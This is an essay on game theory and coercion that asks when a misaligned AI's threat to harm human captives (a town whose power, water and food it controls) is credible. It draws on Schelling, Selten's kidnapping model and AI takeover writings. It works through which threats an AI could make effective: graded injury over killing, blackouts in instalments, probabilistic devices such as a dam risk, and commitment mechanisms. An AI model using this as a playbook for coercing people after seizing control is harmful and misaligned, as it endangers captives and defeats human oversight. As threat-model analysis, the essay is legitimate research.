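# When a misaligned AI's threat to harm human captives should be believed

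## What a threat against captives is, and what makes a threat believable

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. If such a system came to control whether or how a group of people lived, it could use them as hostages. Suppose it runs a town's electricity, water and food deliveries, and it tells a second AI, which values human lives, that the town will suffer unless the second AI hands over a fifth of its computing capacity by Friday. The townspeople are the captives. The second AI is the target, the party whose conduct the sender of the threat wants to change, and it has to judge whether the sender would carry out the threat. No AI has held hostages, so the target has to draw on game theory, human kidnappings and the way states coerce each other, some of which fit this case better than others.

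The target could be a rival AI, as here. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers a milder version of this, in which an outsider coerces someone's AI agent by threatening things that person cares about. The target could also be a surviving human government. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, models AIs and human states as bargaining over resources, and he limits the model to AIs of roughly human-level power because a vastly stronger party would have no need to bargain. If that is right, a government that receives a threat probably still holds something the AI cannot easily take. Or the target could be the captives themselves, if the AI threatens the families of the town's engineers to make them keep a power station running.

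A misaligned AI might have living captives mostly because keeping people alive would take few of its resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans physically alive through an AI's industrial expansion would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, which amounts to well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. A small reason would therefore be enough, and one possible reason is that some other power would offer something in exchange for human survival. But someone could also threaten that power by threatening to harm the captives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions this use of humans only briefly, rates active motives for killing people as unlikely overall, and expects such threats to lead to outcomes worse than death. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, an essay on artificial superintelligence,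 adds that killing is irreversible while preserving people keeps options open. Using them as leverage is one of those options. All of this is speculative, though none of it requires the AI to care about anyone.

### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used the word "threat" more narrowly than most people do. He meant a declared intention to do harm if the target refuses a demand, where doing the harm would also hurt the threatener, who would therefore rather not go through with it. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will shoot him is making a threat, because she would rather not shoot, but if she says she will call the police, she is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway.

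The same message about the town could be a warning or a threat. If the AI is short of electricity and would divert the town's supply to its own machines unless the rival made up the shortfall, the message is a warning, and the rival should believe it once the shortage is confirmed. If the AI has all the electricity it needs, it gains nothing from a blackout, and the message is a threat. The difference is whether the AI would still want to cut the town's power on Saturday, after a refusal. Threateners have an obvious motive to make a threat look like a warning, and Schelling lists among their tactics the bluff that carrying out the harm would hurt them little or even benefit them.

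A promise is a commitment made to the other party, and a bargain needs one whenever it leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Every threat includes a promise that the captives will not be harmed if the other side gives in, which the literature on coercion calls an assurance. Assurances can fail even when both sides want them to hold. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. The AI has a similar difficulty. After the rival delivers the computing capacity, the AI still holds the town and has learned that the rival gives in to threats, so it has a reason to break its promise and threaten the captives again.

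How hard these problems are depends on what the threatener demands. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates deterrence, which aims to stop the target from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it act. "Leave my data centres alone or the town suffers" is a deterrent threat. The AI can make its preparations and wait, and each day the town goes unharmed confirms the assurance. "Hand over a fifth of your capacity" is a compellent demand, and it needs a deadline, some measure of what counts as a fifth, and some assurance that the AI won't demand another fifth next month. Often the threatener can show it is serious only by starting the harm and continuing until the target acts. A demand to stop something already under way, such as a government's siege of the AI's facilities, is much like a compellent one. Believable threats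 and assurances are therefore usually harder to make when demanding action than when demanding inaction.

### Working backwards from a refusal

The smallest game that captures the problem has three steps. The AI makes its demand. The target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the AI either harms the captives or leaves them alone. Put some illustrative numbers on the endings:

- The target gives in: it loses 20 and the AI gains 20.
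- The target refuses and the AI does the harm: the target loses 100 and the AI loses 5.
- The target refuses and the AI does nothing: neither gains or loses.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then asking what someone who foresaw it would do one step earlier. Here the AI decides last. The target has already refused, so harming the town can no longer win the AI anything and would lose it 5. The AI therefore leaves the town alone. The target foresees this and refuses, because it would lose 20 by giving in and nothing by refusing.

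Making the harm more horrible does not help the AI. If the target's loss rises from 100 to 10,000, the AI still prefers losing nothing to losing 5, so the target still refuses. Cutting the AI's own loss from 5 to 1 makes no difference either. The answer changes only when that loss reaches zero or becomes a gain, and with a gain the threat has become a warning. Ellsberg (1968) set out the same choices (the victim resists or complies, the threatener accepts or punishes) in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959. He concluded that threats have a built-in implausibility because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off.

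Schelling argued that we can't judge whether a threat is credible by comparing how much the harm would hurt the target with how much it would hurt the threatener. A target that believes the harm will follow looks only at its own two outcomes, and a target that doesn't believe it ignores the threat, however lopsided the damage would be. He thought the comparison does matter if targets sometimes refuse by mistake, because a threatener may then have to carry out its threat, and one with little to lose will be readier to take that chance. So although *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists harm that falls much more heavily on the target among the features of extortion, this imbalance is probably better evidence of which threats an AI would make than of which ones it would carry out.

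Backward induction also assumes that the target knows the AI's costs, that the AI is free to choose at the last step, and that nothing comes afterwards. These assumptions may be false. An AI with other targets watching might lose more by backing down than by doing the harm. It might also have removed the option of backing down before it sent the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make credible commitments, which AI agents would want for honest cooperation, may also let them make credible threats and so extort. The target usually cannot rule out these possibilities, so it can only estimate how likely the AI is to act after a refusal.

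### When the target should give in

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a study of coercion between states, that a rational target considers how likely the challenger is to punish it if it resists and how likely the challenger is to hold back if it complies. The risk they have in mind after compliance is further demands. For captives, the more pressing worry is that the AI will harm them even if the target complies, but the same two likelihoods matter.

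Let W be what the captives' safety is worth to the target and D what the demand would cost it. Write r for the chance of harm after a refusal and c for the chance of harm after compliance. Refusing has an expected cost of r × W. Giving in costs D for certain, plus c × W. Giving in is therefore the cheaper course when

(r − c) × W > D.

Suppose W = 100 and D = 20. If the target puts the chance of harm at 0.30 after a refusal and 0.05 after compliance, giving in reduces the expected loss from harm by 0.25 × 100 = 25. That is more than the 20 lost by complying, so the target should give in. If the threat stays the same but the assurance gets worse, so that the chance of harm after compliance is 0.15, giving in reduces the expected loss by only 15, and the target should refuse.

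A threat is credible if the target has reason to think the threatener would carry it out after a refusal, and it can be credible without being likely. In the first case the AI would back down seven times in ten, but giving in is still correct because refusing raises the chance of harm by more than D/W, or 0.20. Giving in can also be wrong when the threat is certain to be carried out. In the second case, harm is sure to follow a refusal and 85% likely to follow compliance, so giving in reduces the expected harm by only 15, which is less than the D of 20. A threatener whose assurance is this weak can ask for less, and if D drops to 10, the target should comply. Since a modest demand can succeed even when the target has less confidence in the threat or the assurance, the target has reason to suspect that it is the first of a series. In that case D has to include the later demands as well.

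The AI has a problem because r and c tend to rise together. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. He reports that coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time, and he attributes this largely to targets expecting punishment even if they obey. In 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested a related idea on 1,028 Americans, using an invented crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands. They varied which side had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable, while having kept the bargain made its assurances more believable.

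American survey respondents are a poor guide to how a rival AI would weigh such things, and the size of the effect surely does not transfer, though the reasoning behind it might. A powerful coercer can come back for more and lose little by it, and any competent target could work this out from the coercer's incentives. An AI that controls everything a town eats and drinks has about as much power over its captives as anyone could have, so its assurances are weak from the start. They are weaker still if it demands the target's means of resistance. A government that hands over its last working weapons to save a town gives up D and also raises c.

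### How captives differ from cities under nuclear threat

Much of this theory was developed to deal with nuclear weapons. Schelling compared the nuclear balance of terror to a total exchange of hostages, since each side had the other's population at its mercy. The AI holding the town has given no hostages in exchange, and a human government could not seize an equivalent town in return. Goldstein observes that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, which would make it hard for the two sides to agree on limits, such as how to treat prisoners.

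When the target is a rival AI or a government, the harm also falls on third parties. If the target refuses, it remains physically unharmed and able to retaliate. What it stands to lose, W, depends on how much it cares about the captives. The threatener has to guess this, and the target has a strong incentive to understate it. If the captives themselves are the target, W is their own lives, which makes it much harder for them to understate what they stand to lose.

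The captives are also an asset to the threatener. *The Art of Commitment* describes a film scene in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden, until his mate points out that a man with a cut throat can't tell him anything. Unlike an attacker who destroys a city with a missile, an AI that kills the whole town destroys something it held and was bargaining with. That should lower the target's estimate of r for killing everyone much more than for a blackout.

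An AI in control of the town can also deliver harm in parts, for example through a blackout. Schelling thought that cutting off the food supply might bring submission where nobody would believe a threat of violent death. The threatener gives up little with each step, the first few steps can serve as lessons, and no single step is so terrible that the threatener might back out. In June 1945, French troops occupying a corner of northern Italy announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman got them out by stopping their army's supplies.

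Under the decision rule, gradual harm can pressure a target into giving in only while enough harm remains to be prevented. Suppose the harm to the town comes in ten equal parts, each a loss of 10 to the target, and giving in still means a loss of 20. The first part cannot justify giving in on its own, even if it is certain, because 10 is less than 20. Carrying it out raises the target's estimate of r for the other nine. But giving in cannot undo harm already done, so after eight parts it can prevent a loss of only 20. The target then gains nothing by giving in, even if the AI is sure to finish and its assurance is perfect. *The Art of Commitment* notes the same limit for states, whose pressure can exhaust an opponent until it has nothing left to lose.

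To put numbers on r and c, a target has to check:

1. what harming the captives would cost the AI, including the leverage it would lose;
2. whether the AI is threatening certain harm or only a risk of harm that it does not fully control;
3. whether the captives exist, and whether anyone outside could see the AI harm them or spare them;
4. what the AI did after earlier refusals, and who is watching this one;
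5. whether the AI has bound itself by some mechanism that removes or penalises the option of backing down;
6. what the target's own policy towards threats does to the AI's reasons for making this one and for carrying it out.

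## Working out what harming the captives would cost the AI

In the three-step game, harming the town after a refusal lost the AI 5. That was a net figure, and a target that wants to estimate r needs to know what goes into it. Four quantities matter most. After a refusal, the AI does the harm if

reputation gained + resources saved > future use lost + retaliation and effort.

The reputation gained is what the AI expects to get from later targets who saw it carry out a threat. Resources saved are the electricity, food and guarding it would no longer have to provide. Future use is everything the AI could still have got from the captives, including their work and the concessions others would make to keep them safe. Retaliation is what others would do to the AI in return, and effort is the machinery, energy and attention it would use to harm the captives.

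The test leaves out what the AI demanded, because the target has already refused and harming the captives can't change that, at least if the AI does all the harm at once.

### Killing and injuring

Suppose the AI has threatened to kill everyone in the town. Carrying this out would gain it 20 in reputation and 5 in saved resources, but it would lose 30 in future use of the townspeople and 10 to retaliation and effort. The total loss of 40 exceeds the gain of 25, so the AI leaves them alive. Now suppose it has threatened to injure them by piping in untreated water until people fall ill. It would again gain 20 in reputation and lose 10 to retaliation and effort. It would save no resources, because it would still have to supply the town, but it would lose only 5 in future use. The gain of 20 exceeds the total loss of 15, so the AI carries out the threat.

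These numbers are only illustrative, and a slightly harsher response from a government would remove the margin of 5 in favour of injuring. The gap between losing 30 and losing 5 is more reliable, because an AI that has killed all its captives has no one left to threaten, whereas sick captives are still hostages and now need medicine that the AI can also withhold.

The target can estimate r from even a rough range for the AI's figures. Say it thinks the reputation is worth between 10 and 30 to the AI, with every value equally likely. The AI gains from injuring the captives if the value is above 15, which is three quarters of the range, so r for the injury is 0.75. It gains from killing them only if the value is above 35, so r for the killing is zero. Suppose the target would lose 100 from the deaths, 50 from the injuries and 20 from meeting the demand, and the chance of injury after compliance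 is 0.15. Giving in to the threat of injury then reduces the expected loss from injury by (0.75 − 0.15) × 50 = 30, which is more than the 20 lost by meeting the demand. Giving in to the threat of killing doesn't reduce the expected loss at all. Only the threat of injury gives the target a reason to comply, so an AI that had done this calculation would choose that threat.

The same test separates threats from warnings. The AI gains reputation from the harm only because it announced the harm beforehand, so the target should leave out that gain and ask whether the AI would still want to go ahead. Without the gain, killing leaves the AI 35 worse off overall, and injuring leaves it 15 worse off. Both are therefore threats in Schelling's sense, even though the AI would carry one of them out for the sake of its reputation.

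Killing a few captives is closer to injuring all of them than to killing all of them, because the AI keeps most of their future use. If the town has 3,000 inhabitants who are equally useful to the AI, killing three of them loses it 0.03 in future use, compared with 30 for killing everyone. The reputation it gains may shrink by a much smaller proportion, since three public deaths could frighten other targets nearly as much as a hundred. The familiar argument that a dead hostage is worthless therefore gives the AI a good reason to spare a single captive, or the last few of a group, but very little reason to spare any one person in a crowd.

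### Whether the threat is worth making

The AI has to decide whether to make a threat before anyone can refuse it, and in that decision it will also weigh the demand. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion can be expected to work well only if three conditions all hold. The essay uses an example that also appears in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

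| Condition | Alice's threat | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatener could gain is more than what it would lose by doing the harm | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | The button costs Alice $5,000: 0.2 |
| What the target loses by giving in is less than the further loss if the harm happened | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | Alice demands $9,000: 9 |
| The harm costs the target more than it costs the threatener | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | The button destroys all of Alice's money too: 1 |

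If reputation is left out, the first condition gives the same answer for the town as the cost test: only the threat to injure is worth making. The demand is worth 20 to the AI. Killing would cost it 35, so the ratio of the demand's value to the cost is 0.57. Injuring would cost it 15, which gives a ratio of 1.33.

The condition that compares the two parties' losses is harder to use. Alice and Bob both measure their losses in dollars, but a rival AI's concern for a town and a misaligned AI's stock of computing capacity have no common unit, so the ratio can be almost anything. The example also doesn't isolate that condition, because when the button destroys all of Alice's money, her possible gain also drops to a tenth of her possible loss, which alone would make the threat a poor one.

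A threat can meet all three conditions and still not be credible. If Bob refuses and nobody else is watching, Alice would pay $500 to press the button and get nothing for it. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* doesn't settle how credibility relates to its ratios. The conditions mainly help a target guess which threats to expect.

### Harm in instalments

An AI that harms its captives a little at a time can still get what it demands. Suppose it cuts the town's power one day at a time, and each day leaves it 1.5 units worse off after counting the electricity it saves. Having its demand met is worth 20 units to it. Another day is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of the target giving in by more than 1.5/20, or 7.5 percentage points, even if the AI gains no reputation with anyone else. Inflicting ten days' harm at once would leave the AI 15 units worse off, so it would have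 to raise that chance by more than 75 points to be worthwhile. It would probably not raise the chance at all, because the target would have nothing left to prevent.

Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modeled a version of this in which nuclear states, uncertain about each other, bargain in turns and inflict limited damage to make the threat of further damage more credible. He found that the states prefer relatively small, less destructive options, and that having these options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. Captives can't strike back as Powell's states can, so the finding applies only in part. But the reasoning about cost doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. It suggests that a target should assign a much higher r to a threat to cut the captives' power for a day than to a threat to cut it for a month, and should expect the AI to start with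 the day.

Limited harm also holds back retaliation. Powell explains in *The strategy of limited retaliation* (1990) that a state which has suffered a limited sanction still has something to lose, and fear of losing it may restrain the response. An unlimited sanction removes that restraint. A government whose people are cold but alive has a reason not to bomb the AI's data centres. If the AI kills them all, that reason is gone, although the government may still fear for its other cities. The example above counted the AI's loss from retaliation and effort as 10 for both killing and injuring, which understated the loss from killing. If killing everyone raised that loss to 25, the AI would lose 55 in total and gain 25.

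Small steps lose their advantage if they provoke the same response as large ones. If the first night without power would set off the same air strike as the tenth, the AI suffers the whole strike for a tenth of the effect. A step that loses the AI little is also weak evidence that it will take one that loses it a lot. Cebul and colleagues mention a similar explanation of why American threats so often fail, which is that the United States is powerful enough to carry them out at little loss to itself, so making them reveals little about its determination. If an AI blacks out a town at almost no loss to itself, the target learns that it is willing to cause blackouts, but learns much less about whether it would give up 30 in future use by killing everyone.

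Some threats can't be carried out in stages. *Factors of extortion scenarios* imagines an AI that needs an internet connection to take over the world. It tells an engineer, Bob, to connect it, and threatens that if he refuses, it will kill him after it wins by some other route. The AI couldn't harm Bob until it had won, and by then it would have no demand left to enforce and perhaps nobody left to influence. The essay doubts that the AI could make this threat credible, even though it would give up very little by killing Bob. To be believed, the AI also needs something to gain from carrying out the threat.

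### When the captives are a burden

Now suppose the captives are no use to the AI. It gets no work from them, no other power would give it anything for their safety, and feeding and guarding them uses 5 of its resources. Killing them would take 2 in effort and provoke nobody. Leaving reputation aside, the AI would gain 3 by killing them, so its message is a warning, and the target should believe it. But the target should not necessarily give in, because the AI would still save those resources if it killed the captives after getting what it asked for. If the chance of killing is 0.95 after a refusal and 0.90 after compliance, giving in saves the target an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5. If complying would lose it 20, the target should refuse.

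The same trouble affects every threat to some degree. Future use, retaliation, effort and savings are roughly the same whether the target has refused or complied. If they lower the cost of harming the captives after a refusal, they also lower it after compliance, which makes the threat easier to believe but the assurance that compliance will spare the captives harder to believe. The difference between r and c comes from whatever depends on the target's answer, which in this test is the AI's reputation. Harming the captives after a refusal would build its reputation for carrying out threats, whereas harming them after compliance would damage its reputation for keeping bargains.

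After a refusal, the AI gains 20 in reputation by carrying out its threat, so it does any harm whose net cost is below 20. After compliance, if nobody is keeping track of its bargains, it does any harm whose net cost is below zero. Killing useful captives has a net cost of 35, so the AI does it in neither case. Killing burdensome captives has a net cost of −3, so it does that in both. Injuring useful captives has a net cost of 15, so the AI does it after a refusal but not after compliance. The target should worry most about harm with a net cost between 0 and 20, because complying would prevent it.

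States have run into the same problem. Cebul and colleagues discuss the American demands on Iraq in 2002 and 2003, which Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet if he expected Washington to pursue regime change regardless. The threat was real, and the United States invaded. His position differed from a town's in most ways, but he faced the same choice as a target that expects the AI to kill its captives whatever the target does.

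A target in this position can try to change the AI's costs. Handing over the captives would save the AI as much as killing them. The target could collect them and pay as they are handed over, so that neither side has to trust the other for long. The target could also pay for the captives' upkeep each month, which would make them a source of income instead of an expense. An AI that refuses both offers probably has some other reason for keeping the captives, or for wanting them dead.

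It is uncertain how much of a burden keeping the captives alive would be. Redwood Research's estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive is very low, which implies that an AI that had already expanded would free up only a trivial amount by killing them. Those resources would matter more early on, when electricity and land near the data centres are scarce. But the captives' usefulness could also fall towards zero as the AI grows. Once both the burden and the usefulness are close to zero, how much the AI would lose by harming the captives depends on the retaliation it would face and the effort required.

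### An AI with a stake in what people produce

People might stay useful to the AI because they make things it wants. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish or escape. It wants zinc, which humans produce. Each year it can buy the zinc, seize all of it, or take a share ("taxing"). It never buys, because taxing gets it more. Seizing everything gets it the most that year, but people then have little reason to produce, and output falls permanently.

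Let S be what the AI gets from a first seizure, s what it can seize in each later year, and T the yearly tax. Let δ be its discount factor, meaning how much it values a unit next year compared with a unit now. It taxes if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If a first seizure yields 100, later ones yield 10 and the tax yields 40, the AI will leave people enough to keep working as long as it values next year's zinc at least 60/90, or about two thirds, as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He argues that it would want human output even if it could make zinc better itself, because its computing power would have more valuable uses. He extends the argument to slavery, reasoning that if torture lowers output, a patient owner will avoid it and provide food and healthcare instead.

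If Thompson is right, future use could be very large, which would make a threat to kill a whole working population hard to believe and the assurance easier to trust. But his argument only gives the AI a reason to protect output, so it gives no reason to spare the old or the sick unless harming them would stop others from working. It also rules out only cruelty that serves no purpose, and a threat against captives serves one. If turning off the heating for three days would lose zinc worth 1 and might win a concession worth 20, Thompson's patient autocrat would do it.

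His bleakest case fits hostage-taking even less well. In it, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, and the AI, if it is patient enough, pays them in advance to produce more. It can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but the model doesn't include hurting them to make them produce, which an AI that threatens its captives would probably try.

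*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic about deals that humans might make with a young AI before it becomes a superintelligence. It argues that human honour is an accident of evolution that an AI is unlikely to share, and that nobody can punish the AI for breaking its word once it is powerful. Even if the AI could sincerely bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or a mistake, so they would have no reason to rely on it.

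The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Thompson's AI spares people each year because they will be useful the next, so anyone who can see that they are useful needn't trust its word. The essay's objections do count against his further suggestion that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more, because people would have to believe it would keep to that tax. They also apply to any assurance that has to outlast the captives' usefulness. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would need nothing from humans, and suggests that humans might then have to bribe it to do them less damage.

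So the disagreement is about how long human work would be worth more to the AI than the resources people use. Comparative advantage shows that the AI could gain by giving people the tasks it has least reason to do itself, but it doesn't show that their output would be worth the land and energy they need. A target can look for evidence of how long the AI will need human work. For example, if the AI is building machines to run the power station, the engineers' protection will probably last only until the machines work, and an assurance of their safety beyond that date deserves little weight.

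*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* accepts that two superintelligences might make binding deals if each could read the other's mind well enough to verify what it would do. Its authors' institute wrote programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove that it will cooperate with them, and proved that any two such programs cooperate. A rival AI might therefore be able to verify an assurance that a human government could not.

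### Captors who kill for other reasons

The cost test treats the captives mainly as something to bargain with, but human captors sometimes take people for other reasons. Welsh (2023), in *Terrorist Hostage-Taking in Civil War*, distinguishes taking hostages to bargain from taking them to kill. In the second case, a captor that has already told the population what it forbids seizes people it accuses of disobeying and kills them, often in public, to frighten everyone else. In November 2016, Islamic State seized 40 civilians from their homes in Mosul, accused them of treason, and hung their bodies from electricity poles with the accusation written on their clothes.

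Welsh collected data on 478 hostage-takings by Islamic State in 31 districts of Iraq between 2013 and 2018. In 135 of them, the group accused the victims of acts that undermined its rule, such as spying for enemy forces or organising protests. It killed the victims in 107 of those cases and in 15 of the other 343. After matching cases on the victims' characteristics and allowing for differences between districts and years, Welsh put the predicted chance of killing at about 77% for the accused and 5% for the rest. Killings in Mosul also rose sharply after March 2015, when the group banned people from leaving the city, compared with an estimate Welsh built from other parts of Iraq. That estimate drew almost entirely on a single governorate, so it is weaker support than the case counts.

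The data may well exaggerate the difference between 79% and 4%, though their limitations seem unlikely to explain all of it. They are observational, and Welsh describes Islamic State as an extreme case. Hostage-takings in war zones often go unreported. Islamic State also publicised its accusations when it killed people, so an accusation may be easier to find in the record when the victim died.

These hostages were of almost no further use as bargaining chips, and the reputation Islamic State wanted was among the people it still ruled. It lost little of its hold over the rest by killing a few of them. An AI would have a similar motive only if it depended on its captives' obedience. One that needs a town's engineers to keep working might want to harm a saboteur to deter others, while one that runs the town with its own machines would gain much less from doing so.

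Captors also kill hostages they had meant to trade. In 2009 the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines killed a schoolteacher after the family refused to pay a $42,000 ransom. A target therefore needs to know who the captives are as well as how many. If they include people the AI has its own reasons to kill, such as engineers who know how to shut it down, then c for those people may be nearly as high as r, and giving in to the demand does little to protect them.

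## Threats that carry a chance of harm rather than a certainty

In the earlier example, killing everyone in the town would have left the AI 35 worse off and gained it only 20 in reputation, so it would have spared them after a refusal. The AI could shrink that threat without choosing a milder harm by threatening a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, which would cut its average loss from 35 to about 9. Schelling devoted two chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* to threats like this. He argued that a threat can be bigger than it needs to be, that a fraction of it is often enough, and that the threatener must not fully control whether the harm happens.

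### How large a chance the threat needs

Someone who makes a promise has to deliver on it if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Promising more than necessary therefore wastes the excess, but threatening more than necessary loses nothing as long as the target gives in. A person who has only a grenade, and would have preferred tear gas, can usually get the same result by threatening to use the grenade.

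Threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the threatened harm. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not have arrived, or the target may be unable to comply. Because a threat may fail, the threatener has a reason to prefer a smaller harm. If the harm can't be divided, threatening a chance of it has much the same effect as threatening a smaller harm.

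The probability has to be large enough to move the target. In the terms used so far, and assuming the AI can be trusted to spare the captives after compliance, it has to exceed D/W. (Schelling's own formula is equivalent, in different units.) It also has to be small enough for the threat to be worth making. Let P be the chance that the target refuses whatever the AI threatens, G what the AI gains if the target gives in, and L what it loses by doing the harm. The threat is worth making only if the probability of harm is below

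(1 − P) × G / (P × L).

Suppose W = 100, D = 20, G = 20 and L = 35, and the target has a 50% chance of refusing regardless. A threat of certain death has an expected value to the AI of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 35 = −7.5, so the AI would do better to say nothing. A threat of a 25% chance of death would still persuade any target that can be persuaded, because 25% is more than D/W. Its expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.25 × 35, or about 5.6. Any probability between 20% and 57% would be worth threatening, and the AI would prefer one near the bottom of that range.

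The calculation treats P as fixed. Schelling pointed out that this is a special assumption. It fits a case where some burglars steal for money and are deterred by a modest risk of prison, while the rest steal for fun and can't be deterred at all. If targets differ by degrees, a higher probability of harm persuades more of them, so an AI that is unsure how much the target values the town might threaten a probability well above D/W. Either way, the target shouldn't assume that an AI is half-hearted because it states a modest probability, since an AI that had thought carefully would probably choose one.

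### Taking the last decision out of the AI's hands

All of this assumes that the AI would run the risk after a refusal. Backward induction still gives a reason to doubt this, because a one-in-four chance of losing 35 is an expected loss of 8.75, and the AI gets nothing in return unless other targets are watching. If it announces only that it may kill the townspeople, it admits that the decision is still its own, and the target can guess what it would decide. Schelling's answer was that the decision has to depend partly on something outside the threatener's control, such as an accident, a third party or a fault in its own procedures. The threatener can then say that it may do the harm and that even it can't be sure.

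Schelling's example is two climbers roped together near a drop, one of whom wants something from the other. If he threatens to jump, she has no reason to believe him, since he would die too. But he can walk down onto the uneven slope above the drop, where neither of them knows how likely he is to slip. He doesn't intend to fall and would do his best to save himself, but he might fall anyway and drag her with him. Schelling describes the brink as a curve that gets steeper, with no clear edge where a climber could stand safely and decide whether to jump.

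He thought the ideal device would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner can't stop it until the other side complies. For the town, the equivalent might be a mechanism with a 2% chance each day of opening a dam upstream. The chance that the dam will have opened is about 18% after ten days and 45% after thirty.

With a device like this, both r and c in the decision rule depend on how long the mechanism runs, even though the daily risk stays at 2%. Say the target needs five days to hand over the computing capacity. Even if it starts at once, the town faces five days of risk, so c is at least 9.6%. If the AI would leave the mechanism running for thirty days after a refusal, r is 45%. The difference is about 36 percentage points, well above the D/W of 20%, so the target should comply. If the AI would back down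 after ten days, r is only 18% and the difference is about 9 points, so the target should refuse.

Schelling made a similar point with the example of a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker has time to obey, so the driver has to pick a speed whose risk he can accept for that long. A threat that takes effect only if the target does something forbidden can be as large as the threatener likes. But when the danger begins as soon as the AI makes its demand, too high a risk could harm the captives before anyone has time to comply. An AI demanding something that takes months to deliver would therefore have to keep the daily risk very low.

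Each daily blackout leaves the target with less harm to prevent, whereas the dam threat carries a daily risk, so the whole town may still be there to save on the thirtieth day. A month without disaster is also poor evidence that the danger was imaginary. Schelling compared it to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no reason to think the game is safe.

### Selten's kidnapping game

The economist Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, put a chance of this kind into a model of ransom bargaining. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his game and extend it. It goes as follows:

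1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands D.
2. The family offers C, which can be anything from nothing to D.
3. With probability a(1 − C/D), the kidnapper kills the hostage although he gains nothing by it. Here a is a constant between 0 and 1. It is the chance of a killing if the family offers nothing. Offering half the demand halves it, and offering the full demand removes it.
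4. Otherwise the kidnapper makes a rational choice between releasing the hostage in return for C and killing the hostage.
5. The police catch him with probability q. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

The family loses W if the hostage dies. The kidnapper loses X if the police catch him after a release, Y if he kills and escapes, and Z if he kills and they catch him, where Z is at least as large as X.

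At step 4, releasing the hostage is worth (1 − q)C − qX to the kidnapper, and killing is worth −(1 − q)Y − qZ. If he escapes, he gets C by releasing the hostage, which is better than losing Y by killing, even when C is zero. If the police catch him, he loses X if he released the hostage and Z if he killed, and X is no larger than Z. He therefore never kills by rational choice, whatever the family offers, and every death in the game happens at step 3.

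The family wants to minimise its expected loss. Writing α for a(1 − C/D), that loss is

(1 − α)(1 − q)C + αW.

A higher offer means paying more if the hostage comes home, but it also lowers α. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the best offer:

C = W / (2(1 − q)) − (1 − a)D / (2a),

as long as the result lies between zero and D. If it is above D, the family pays in full, and if it is below zero, the family offers nothing. Between those limits a higher demand leads to a lower offer. Each unit of ransom reduces the chance of death by a/D, so the more the kidnapper asks for, the less safety a unit buys.

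The kidnapper does best with the largest demand that the family will meet in full. Putting C = D in the formula and solving for D gives

D = aW / ((1 + a)(1 − q)).

With a = 0.2, W = 120 and q = 0, the best demand is 20. The table shows the outcomes of demands around 20, assuming that killing the hostage lowers the kidnapper's payoff by 35.

| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance of death | Family's expected loss | Kidnapper's expected gain |
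|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 10 | 12% | 23.2 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 20% | 24 | −7 |

If the kidnapper asks for 25 instead of 20, the family halves its offer, and there is a 12% chance of a death that neither side wants. If he asks for 30, the family offers nothing. So a captor who kills one time in five when the family pays nothing can get a sixth of what the family would give to be certain of the hostage's life. Even as *a* approaches 1, the best demand rises only to about 60, which is half of *W*. The family benefits from being able to offer part of the ransom. If it could only pay in full or refuse, the kidnapper could ask for up to 24, because the family's expected loss from refusing would be 0.2 × 120 = 24.

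A chance of capture raises the ransom. If q rises to 0.25, the best demand goes up to 26.7, because the family has a one-in-four chance of recovering its money and so will hand over more. The kidnapper's expected takings stay at 20, and he has to subtract a quarter of X from them. A target dealing with an AI shouldn't concede more for this reason unless it could get back what it gave. It might reclaim computing capacity after defeating the AI, but it could hardly reclaim a secret.

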